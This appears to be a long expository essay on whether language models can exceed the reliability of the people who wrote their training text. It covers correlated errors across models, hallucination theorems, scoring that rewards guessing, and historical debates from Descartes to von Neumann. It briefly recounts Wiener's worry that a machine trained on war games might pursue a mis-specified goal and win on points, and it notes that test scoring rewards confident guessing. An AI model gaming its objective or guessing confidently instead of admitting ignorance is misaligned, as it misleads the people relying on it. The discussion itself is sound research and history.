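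Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can pick the same one without having learned it from the same source. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. On average, pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than these estimates predicted, although part of the excess may just reflect questions that are hard for every model.

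A faulty answer key can also make models appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it compared got wrong. Some of the models' agreement on the same "wrong" answer came from flaws in the test.

Even errors that models really do share don't have to come from human text, because developers use similar post-training methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. The measurements show that models' errors are far from independent, but they don't show how many began as human errors.

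### Using one model to check another

When two models share errors, one is less likely to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose each chooses the wrong one of two answers 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second model would disagree with 92% of the first one's mistakes. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. (A correlation of 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated, and 1 that they were wrong on exactly the same items.) At 0.56, both models would be wrong together about 4.8% of the time, and the second would disagree with only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

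Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

models with unrelated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes, and at that correlation no number of extra models could raise the figure above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made this about 0.02%. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made their errors slightly more alike.

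Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on such tasks. This comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators gave. If most of them misread a sentence, their mistaken answer was counted as correct.

Adding weaker models can make a panel's errors more varied without making its verdicts more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' panel of three leading models chose the better of two responses 93.3% of the time by majority vote, but had only 1.4 effective votes. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time. Pooling can still help when there are few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt had only about 2.6 effective votes but together did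 better than any one of them.

Agreement between models is much better evidence that an answer is correct when the models' wrong answers tend to differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took twelve solutions by one model to each of 30 competition mathematics problems, then selected among them using the answers of that model and three others, all from different developers. This method picked a correct solution for 17 problems, compared with 11 when Liu took the most common of the twelve answers. None of the twelve solutions to the other 13 problems was correct, so no selection method could have done better.

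Liu also measured how often all the models gave the same wrong answer, an error that voting can't detect. This never happened on the competition problems, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but it happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions from a broad academic test. The models' errors in competition mathematics are therefore more like the independent errors in the opening example, while their errors on some academic questions are more like those from a shared belief.

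Medicine has examples of both cancelling and shared errors, but models can make the same mistakes on the difficult cases where a second opinion would be most valuable. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on real patient cases chosen for their difficulty. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery. These few cases can't show how often models share errors in ordinary practice.

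Kim and colleagues found that a model that judges other models by comparing their answers with its own overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

People who want a more independent second opinion can look for models that write differently. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of two models by how much one's answers to open-ended prompts helped to compress the other's. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found that the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. But the relationship across pairs is weak, and they haven't tested whether choosing models this way makes a panel more accurate.

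### Correcting a shared mistake from other evidence

A vote counts only what authors say directly about a question, but a corpus may contain other evidence about it. Most authors may give the popular explanation of lift, but a reader who finds a description of the Cambridge smoke experiment can work out that it is wrong. If models can do this too, they are not bound by the 80% limit on voting in the opening example.

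One of Krestnikov's smaller experiments comes closest to a direct test. The corpus contained consistent false rules, as before, and also steps that checked results using other kinds of mathematics. With these steps, the smallest model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one 71% of the time, up from 47%, and the 86-million-parameter model did so 60% of the time, up from 51%. In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the false rules and added correct problems of other types. When these made up a quarter of the corpus, the smallest model's success on calculus problems rose from 35% to 56%, but it fell again when they made up half.

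Both results suggest that other evidence can weaken a shared error, but neither is conclusive. Krestnikov measured them only by comparing pairs of solutions, the method that had produced misleading results in the withdrawn experiments. The checking steps were also part of the same problems that contained the errors, whereas evidence against a popular belief may be in a document that never mentions that belief. Abreu and colleagues' model combined facts from different authors only 34% of the time, even though no author in that experiment had written anything false.

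A better experiment would combine the two designs:

1. Invent a world of fictional facts, and write a corpus in which 60% of the statements on certain topics make the same false claim and 40% give the truth.
2. Make two versions of this corpus. To one, add documents that never mention the false claims but contain measurements from which a careful reader could work out the truth. To the other, add the same amount of unrelated text.
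3. Train models of several sizes on each version.
4. Train all of them briefly to answer questions on other topics truthfully, then ask about the false claims at temperature zero.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for repeating the false claim 60% of the time, even if the model could work out the truth. Without the brief extra training, a model that had learned the truth might therefore look the same as one that hadn't.

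A model that only repeated the most common answer would give the false answer after training on either version. If models trained with the measurements gave the true answer and those trained with the unrelated text didn't, the former would have corrected the majority's mistake by using evidence the majority had ignored. If even the largest models kept giving the false answer, shared errors would limit reliability as the inheritance view expects, at least for this kind of training. Researchers could also vary how many steps of reasoning separate the measurements from the truth, since a model might manage one step but not three.

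## Whether mathematics sets a ceiling on reliability

If a theorem already limited how reliable a model could become, that experiment would be unnecessary. People cite several theorems as proof of such a limit. These theorems concern information that a question leaves out, facts too rare to learn, and problems that no program can solve.

### Information that the question leaves out

Someone might ask a chatbot what temperature water boils at in their kitchen without saying where the kitchen is. Majumdar uses information theory's measures of uncertainty to derive a general limit from this kind of missing information.

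The entropy of an answer, $H(Y)$, measures in bits how uncertain the answer is before anyone sees the question. Suppose the kitchen is equally likely to be in any of four towns, each with a different boiling point. Two yes-or-no questions would identify the town, so the entropy is 2 bits. Now suppose that everyone who asks also mentions whether they live in the mountains, and that this always rules out two of the towns. The uncertainty that remains after reading the question $X$ is $H(Y \mid X) = 1$ bit. The difference is the mutual information, which is how much the question reveals about the answer:

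$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the share of the uncertainty that the question removes:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

In this example, it is one half.

The proof that no model can exceed the ceiling uses the data processing inequality. If a model can learn about the kitchen only from the question, its output $\hat{Y}$ can't carry more information about the answer than the question does, so $I(\hat{Y};Y) \le I(X;Y)$. In the same way, a photocopier can't restore detail missing from a blurred page. The inequality holds for a model of any size or design.

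Majumdar splits the gap between the ceiling and 1 into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable part, $\delta_r$, is uncertainty that more context, such as the name of the town, would remove. The subjective part, $\delta_u$, would remain no matter how much context was added, as when someone asks which town is the nicest. Extra context, including results from search or other tools, can raise the ceiling by at most $\delta_r$.

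In arithmetic, the ceiling on reliability is 1 because the question determines the answer. The ceiling is also 1 for formal proof, provided that every proof the checker accepts counts as the same answer. A model may still fall short of that ceiling. GPT-3, for example, failed to multiply 1241 by 123. Even factoring the product of two huge primes has a ceiling of 1, because the ceiling depends on whether the information is present, not on how hard it is to extract.

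The ratio is also a poor measure of reliability. A model that answered every yes-or-no question wrong would still score the maximum of 1, because its answers would contain everything needed to work out the truth.

A ceiling of zero is also compatible with high reliability. Suppose 100 people ask, in exactly the same words, at what temperature water boils in their kitchens. Ninety of them live by the sea and ten live in Denver. The ceiling is zero because the wording doesn't reveal who lives where, but a model that always answers "100 °C" is right 90% of the time.

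Majumdar does prove a separate bound on how often answers are wrong. If a model has to name one of $M$ equally likely answers and only an exact match counts, it fails at least this often:

$$1 - \frac{1}{\log_2 M} - R^*$$

The bound is valid but can be very loose. With 1,024 possible answers (10 bits) and a question that reveals 2 of those bits, the bound implies that every model fails at least 70% of the time. In fact, 256 answers remain, so even the best guess fails 99.6% of the time. For the four towns, the bound is zero, although the best guess is wrong half the time.

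Majumdar looked for signs of different ceilings in public test results. On the mathematics tests where the leading models had nearly equal scores, they were close to perfect. On most of the writing tests, the leading scores had also converged, but well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but inconsistent marking could have the same effect, and Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

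### What the model already knows, and what counts as the answer

Majumdar says missing world knowledge is one of the things that lower the ceiling for factual questions. But a model asked about coughing has already trained on text about coughing. If we count the corpus as part of the context, the ceiling becomes what anyone could infer from the question and the corpus together. That is the standard of the ideal reader of authors X, Y and Z, who could be more reliable than the best of them.

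The limit also depends on what $Y$ stands for. If $Y$ is what a person will write next, disagreement among writers limits how well a model can predict it. When 40% of passages endorsed the coughing myth, even a perfect predictor had an average penalty of 0.67, which is the entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ in natural-log units. But if $Y$ is the true answer, that disagreement adds no uncertainty. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, so a model that always answered "no" would always be right.

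### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a limit on reliability that applies even when every statement in the training corpus is true. The limit concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as a stranger's birthday or what they had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule from other examples.

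Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, so 20% of the statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate takes this share as the probability that the next such statement will be about someone not already in the corpus. Ten statements are too few for an accurate estimate, but with millions it works well.

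A model that writes about birthdays in the same proportions as people do will write about someone new 20% of the time. It has no information about that person's birthday, so it picks one of 365 dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 20% of its birthday statements are therefore false.

The model may remember all of the once-mentioned birthdays correctly. Their number matters because it indicates how many birthdays the corpus leaves out.

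A larger corpus doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It repeats some facts but also introduces new obscure people, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data the share of items seen once stays roughly constant as the data grow. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's most general bound no longer sets any limit once the corpus is large enough, and that they remove this dependence on corpus size by assuming that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others.

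### Generating true statements and recognising them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues derive this limit from a more general relationship between how often a model writes false statements and how badly it does on a test of telling true statements from false ones.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Half the items in the test come from the true statements in the text, and the other half are errors picked at random. To take the test, the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and rejects it otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways:

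1. It may accept an error. The test contains each particular error with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model writes this one with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Such errors are therefore at least twice as common in its writing as in the test.
2. It may reject a true statement. A model that fits its corpus gives the rejected statements about the same total probability as they have in the text. But each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ in the model, so the true ones can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total. The rest must go to errors.

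Adding the two cases gives

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of false statements in the model's writing and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total they have in the text. Next-token prediction keeps $\delta$ small. If the accepted statements had too much or too little probability, scaling them all up or down would reduce the training penalty.

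For example, a question about a birthday that is missing from the training text has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose people in the text always give a date, so the model never writes "I don't know" and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then implies an error rate of at least $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 99.7%.

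For arbitrary facts in general, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, and $s$ is the share of examples whose question receives an answer exactly once. If a corpus has 100 million statements about birthdays and $s$ is 20%, a model with $\delta = 0$ gets at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some model with $\delta = 0$ would get no more than about 20.1% wrong, so the lower bound can't be raised much. With a million statements, the lower bound falls below 8%.

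All 100 million statements in this example are true, so the model is much less reliable than the people who wrote them, and its errors don't come from copying mistakes. Kalai and colleagues would expect even more errors if the corpus also contained false birthdays.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the rate of false statements changes with the share of facts seen once in training. The size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that they focused on its direction instead of estimating an exact formula.

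The theorem also can't explain every invented fact. Most published articles are listed in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Yet models have invented them, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

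Lowering the temperature doesn't help with facts that the corpus omits, because there are no authors' answers to pool. If a person's birthday isn't in the corpus, a model at temperature zero gives the same date every time someone asks for it, and that date is almost certainly wrong.

### How a model can avoid the errors by not answering

A model could avoid stating false birthdays by answering "I don't know" whenever it had no information. This already counts as a valid response under the bound, but adding more such responses to the corpus isn't enough. People who write about an obscure person's birthday usually know it, so a base model that imitates them will give a date.

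Developers can change this during post-training by teaching the model to abstain where it lacks information. Its output then no longer matches the text, which makes $\delta$ large, and the bound no longer requires any errors. Such a model is miscalibrated only in this technical sense, and the confidence it states to users can still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their theorem as proof that it is inevitable in general.

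Abstaining doesn't produce more right answers. If the corpus lacks the information for 20% of birthday questions, the model can get only about 80% right, whether it guesses or abstains on the rest. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can still avoid hallucinating.

Developers have a reason not to teach models to abstain, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this marking scheme.

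"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 75%, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ if it answers, while one that is 70% sure has an expected score of $-0.2$.

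Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple way of making four leading models of late 2025 abstain. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. (The percentages of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another.)

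| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5's share of right answers fell by seven percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by thirty. It got about 75% of the questions it answered right, compared with 53% without the check. Most users would probably prefer the checked version, but a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank it lower.

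When the questions stated the penalty for mistakes, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the check, all four models still guessed too often, and at penalties of three or nine points they scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

This kind of check works best on invented details, which tend to change from one attempt to the next. It can miss a popular myth that the model repeats.

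### Problems that no program can solve

In 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the right answers.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) presents a similar argument. If the models and the questions are both numbered, the right answer to each question can be defined as something other than the most probable answer from the model with the same number. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. The paper's informal example is to ask a model for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating, and people can't pass the equivalent test either.

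*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that was wrong only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make only seven mistakes in the first million questions. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control*, making errors negligible in this way requires enough training data of sufficient quality.

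The right answers in these proofs are chosen so that the models get them wrong, but there are also natural questions that no program can always answer correctly. The best known is whether a given program will eventually stop. If a program F always answered this correctly, a programmer could write another program that uses F to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, so F would be wrong about it.

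Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may abstain. Such a system can avoid every mistake by never answering, so what matters is how much it can answer without error. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove some statements, refute others, and leave the rest unsettled. Imamura shows that no program that always replies can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the unsettled ones. A program could answer every settled statement correctly by searching for a proof or refutation for as long as it took, but it would search forever on an unsettled one.

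Such limits don't apply to every part of mathematics. Imamura gives the example of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every statement. They also don't apply to a fixed, finite list of questions, because a program could look up the answers in a table. Building the table might be hard, but not for the reasons in these proofs. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real models are wrong.

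### Learning from examples when some are false

Another group of theorems deals directly with mistakes in the training data, using a game devised by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. An opponent secretly chooses a "language" (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is new and valid. If the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner can always succeed.

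*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies what changes when the opponent can include false strings among the examples. In its main example, the strings are arranged in infinitely many columns, each infinitely long, and the secret language consists of one or more whole columns. If every example is valid, the learner needs only one, because after seeing a string from column 7, it can safely produce others from that column.

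If one example may be false, the learner has to wait for two from the same column. The opponent can delay this indefinitely by first giving one example from each of many columns. The learner still succeeds eventually, but nobody can set a deadline before the examples arrive. Li and Zhang prove that allowing one false example makes such a deadline impossible for some collections, but that allowing more, as long as the number is finite, doesn't make it impossible for any others. If two examples may be false, the learner can wait for three from the same column.

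The number of errors in a real corpus grows in proportion to its size, which is harder for a learner to handle than a fixed number. Li and Zhang cite Mehrotra, Velegkas, Yu and Zhou, who showed that a learner can succeed on every collection whose languages can be numbered if and only if the proportion of false examples shrinks towards zero.

Success in this game means never making another mistake, so the result does not prove that a model trained on error-ridden text must be unreliable. A learner that kept making one mistake in every million strings would fail, even if 30% of its examples had been false. The opponent can also choose the false strings to be as misleading as possible, which authors who make errors independently do not do.

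Succeeding in the game doesn't make a learner very useful either. One that produces only strings from column 7 is never wrong, but it leaves out the rest of the language. Li and Zhang mention separate research on this trade-off between correctness and breadth.

### Whether any theorem ties a model to its authors

A theorem showing that a model can't be more reliable than the people who wrote its training text would need a limit that depended on how often those people were wrong. The limits on answering incomplete questions, recalling unseen facts and solving undecidable problems would all remain even if the writers made no errors. Kalai and colleagues recognise that models copy false statements, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", but they don't treat this formally. The results on learning from false examples do depend on the writers' errors, but they only determine when a learner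 can stop making mistakes altogether.

*Transcendence* comes closest to establishing a mathematical ceiling. It proves that a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts can't outperform the best of them, but the proof assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 and that the experts don't choose which subjects they write about.

The theorems do set a firmer limit on what a model can learn about facts missing from its training text. Nearly everyone who wrote that text knows their own birthday, but a model can't reliably give a birthday that isn't in the text unless it can look it up or someone tells it.

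## Whether a less reliable maker can produce a more reliable mind

Many people doubt that a model could be more reliable than its authors because they believe that a maker can't give what it lacks, an idea much older than these theorems. In The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, Kevin Kelly asks where the extra intelligence would come from if people built a machine smarter than themselves. He considers only two answers, that it comes from nothing or that a still greater intelligence behind the maker already had it.

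### What Descartes and Lovelace claimed

René Descartes gave the idea its best-known form in the Third Meditation (1641), where he claimed that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He thought a stone, for example, can't begin to exist unless its cause contains everything that is in the stone, either in the same form or in a higher one. He used this principle to argue for God's existence. He had an idea of an infinite being, and he thought a finite mind like his own couldn't have been the source of it.

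This claim is about degrees of reality, and Descartes recognized very few of them. When Thomas Hobbes asked what "more reality" could mean, Descartes answered that a substance has more reality than a property, and an infinite substance has more than a finite one. A careless clerk and an accurate calculating machine are both finite substances, so neither ranks above the other on this scale.

Descartes also wrote that something more perfect can't have something less perfect as its total cause, and someone could count reliability as a perfection. Critics objected that sun, rain and earth produce flies, as people then believed, although flies are alive and the other three aren't. He replied in part that if flies have some perfection that sun, rain and earth lack, then these can't be their total cause. The same reply works for a machine that learns. If a program plays better chess than its programmer,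 the programmer wasn't the total cause of its play.

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her remark is about originality, and an unoriginal machine can still be very reliable. Luigi Menabrea's article, which her notes accompanied, put "rigid accuracy" first among the engine's advantages because people make so many slips in long calculations. An engine that follows a person's method without slipping will therefore be right more often than the person.

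Her remark does bear on reliability, because it implies that the engine would also have followed bad orders. The best-known part of her notes is a table of instructions for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many mathematical formulas. One step, as printed, divides two quantities the wrong way round. Even a mechanically perfect engine would have carried out that step and produced a wrong number.

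### Turing's surprises and his child machine

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought her objection appealed to people because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. But someone can write a program that lists prime numbers without knowing that the ten-thousandth is 104,729.

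A surprising answer may still be wrong. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which come from faults in the machinery, and errors of conclusion, which occur when a machine that works as designed outputs something false. He gave the example of a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. Such a machine will sometimes be wrong even if none of its parts fails. Nearly all of a language model's false statements are errors of conclusion.

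Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared this process to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine.

The teacher therefore doesn't need to know how to build the finished mind, which answers Lovelace's point about originality. But the teacher still decides which changes to keep, and so can pass on false beliefs, as a language model's raters can.

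### Ashby's chess player and Bigelow's objection

In 1952, at a conference on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He wanted to know whether a designer who played badly could build a machine with deeper strategy than the designer had, not just one that won by calculating faster.

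He answered yes and described a two-step process. First, a source of random variation supplies moves and strategies, including ones the designer would never have thought of. The machine then plays, keeping what tends to win and dropping what tends to lose, so the designer never has to judge whether a move is good.

The engineer Julian Bigelow objected at the same meeting that randomness adds no information. He was right, but the machine can get information from the results of its games. Suppose it has 1,024 possible strategies, and any of them could be the best. Identifying the best one takes 10 bits of information, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Choosing strategy 617 at random gives no information about whether it is good. A game that ends in a win or a loss can supply up to one bit, so the machine needs at least ten games.

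The machine will need far more games, because the better player sometimes loses. It takes about 400 games to distinguish a strategy that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50%. If the machine tried a thousand equally good strategies for only ten games each, about one of them would probably win all ten by luck, and the machine would keep it.

The information comes from the results of the games, which depend on the rules of chess and on how the opponent replies. The designer supplied the rules, but knowing them is very different from knowing which strategies work best under them. A machine that tried its strategies in numerical order would learn just as much from its games. Bigelow's objection therefore applies to the random source but does not refute Ashby's conclusion.

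Ashby himself made much the same point in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He calculated that if someone read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a code, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air would spell out $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ more than a hundred thousand times a second. They would also spell out false equations, such as $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 2$. A child who doodles equations becomes a mathematician by learning not to write the false ones. Ashby concluded that people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, since new ideas are easy to generate and the skill is in choosing among them.

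He then addressed the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select. He suggested that medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. Yet a stoker who shovels coal can drive a whole factory, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Selection can also work in two stages. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to call makes a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

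The example also shows that a selection amplified in this way is only as reliable as whatever guides it. The other 14.6 bits come from whoever compiled the directory. If the directory lists the wrong number for Green, the secretary will find that wrong number every time.

Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and was designed to keep all four needles steady at the centre. When they moved away, it changed its internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, until they settled. Ashby hadn't worked out which combinations would succeed. He only had to specify what counted as success, and the needles' behaviour determined which settings the machine kept.

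Such a search can take impossibly long. With a thousand settings of a hundred values each, there are $100^{1000}$ combinations, and no conceivable machine could try them all. If each setting can be tested separately, only 100,000 tests are needed, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby expected many real problems to fall between these extremes. Moves in chess are hard to test separately, because a loss after forty moves doesn't show which move caused it.

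According to the introduction to the reprinted papers, Ashby's view is that the environment is part of the chess player's true designer, because it sends the machine information. This is close to Descartes' own reply about the flies. It is also a third answer to Kelly. The extra ability can come from a world that rewards some attempts and not others, so it needn't come from nothing or from a greater mind. Natural selection has no intelligence, but which animals survive depends on predators, food and climate.

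### Wiener, Samuel and what the programmer put in

By 1960 Arthur Samuel of IBM had built a working example, a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It chose moves by scoring positions, and each score combined features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Samuel reported that in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could learn to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that he thought might matter, but not how much weight each feature deserved or even whether it was good or bad.

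Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used such programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to argue against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that wasn't put into it. He thought that they showed originality and that learning machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel replied in the same journal four months later, insisting that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's intentions or follow from them (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

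Samuel took this side even though his program could beat him. He and Wiener agreed about how well it played but disagreed about whether a machine has a will of its own and how dangerous it might become. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" and credited computers with much greater reliability than the brain.

Samuel's slogan can be read in two ways. If what he "put in" includes everything that follows from the rules and the program, the slogan is true, but it sets no limit on how well the program could play. If it includes only what Samuel knew or could do himself, his own results refute the slogan, because the program's weights came from play. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, argues that people believe computers do only what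 they are programmed to do because they confuse form with content. A programmer has to follow the grammar of the language exactly, but can use it to express quite loose ideas.

Some of the maker's limits carried over to the programs. Wiener noted that the checkers programs were clumsy at the end of a game because most of them used one strategy throughout, and a nearly empty board needs a different one. Reweighting cannot make up for a feature or distinction that the programmer left out.

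Wiener was more worried about mistakes in the definition of success. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so the military would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, practice would make the machine better at pursuing the wrong goal, and Wiener warned that it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

### Von Neumann's reliable circuits

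Ashby's machine gets its corrections from outside, but John von Neumann showed that unreliable parts can also correct one another. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) deals with networks of simple components that he called organs. Each organ has a few input lines and one output line, and every line is either on or off. In any operation, an organ gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other organs.

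Without correction, such errors build up. Suppose a memory stores a single "on" by sending it round a loop, and each pass has a 0.5% chance of flipping it. After 100 passes, the memory is right 68% of the time, and after 500 it is barely better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's remedy was the majority organ, which has three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. A designer builds three copies of a network and feeds their outputs into one. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the new error rate is

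$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

The $\eta$ term is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and the rest allows for mistakes by the majority organ itself. If that organ fails 1% of the time and each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the result is wrong 3.7% of the time. A second round of tripling lowers this to 1.4%.

Further rounds hardly help, because the error rate settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, since a single organ produces the final output and is wrong 1% of the time. This looks like the old principle, with the last component in place of the maker.

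Voting also can't hold the errors down if the components are too unreliable. When $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, the output after many rounds is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann had a method that works on any network, but he could prove that it succeeds only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.73%, though he didn't regard that figure as fundamental. Each further step in a calculation also roughly triples the number of organs, so 160 steps need about $2 \times 10^{76}$, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

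He removed the limit set by the last component by having many components produce the output together. This design, which he called multiplexing, replaces each line with a bundle of many lines. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a failure.

Calculating with bundles tends to make the lines in each bundle disagree more, so each calculation is followed by a stage that brings them closer to agreement. This stage can be built from majority organs that each take three lines from the bundle. If the organs make no mistakes and a share $\alpha$ of the lines is on beforehand, the share afterwards is about $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. A bundle that is 90% on becomes 97.2% on after one such stage and 99.8% on after two.

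For his full design, which used a different basic organ, von Neumann found that $\varepsilon$ had to be below 1.07%. Above that, no bundle is large enough. Below it, larger bundles make failure as rare as anyone likes. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance that one multiplexed operation fails is roughly as follows (the figures include a later editor's corrections):

| Lines in each bundle | Chance of failure |
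|---|---|
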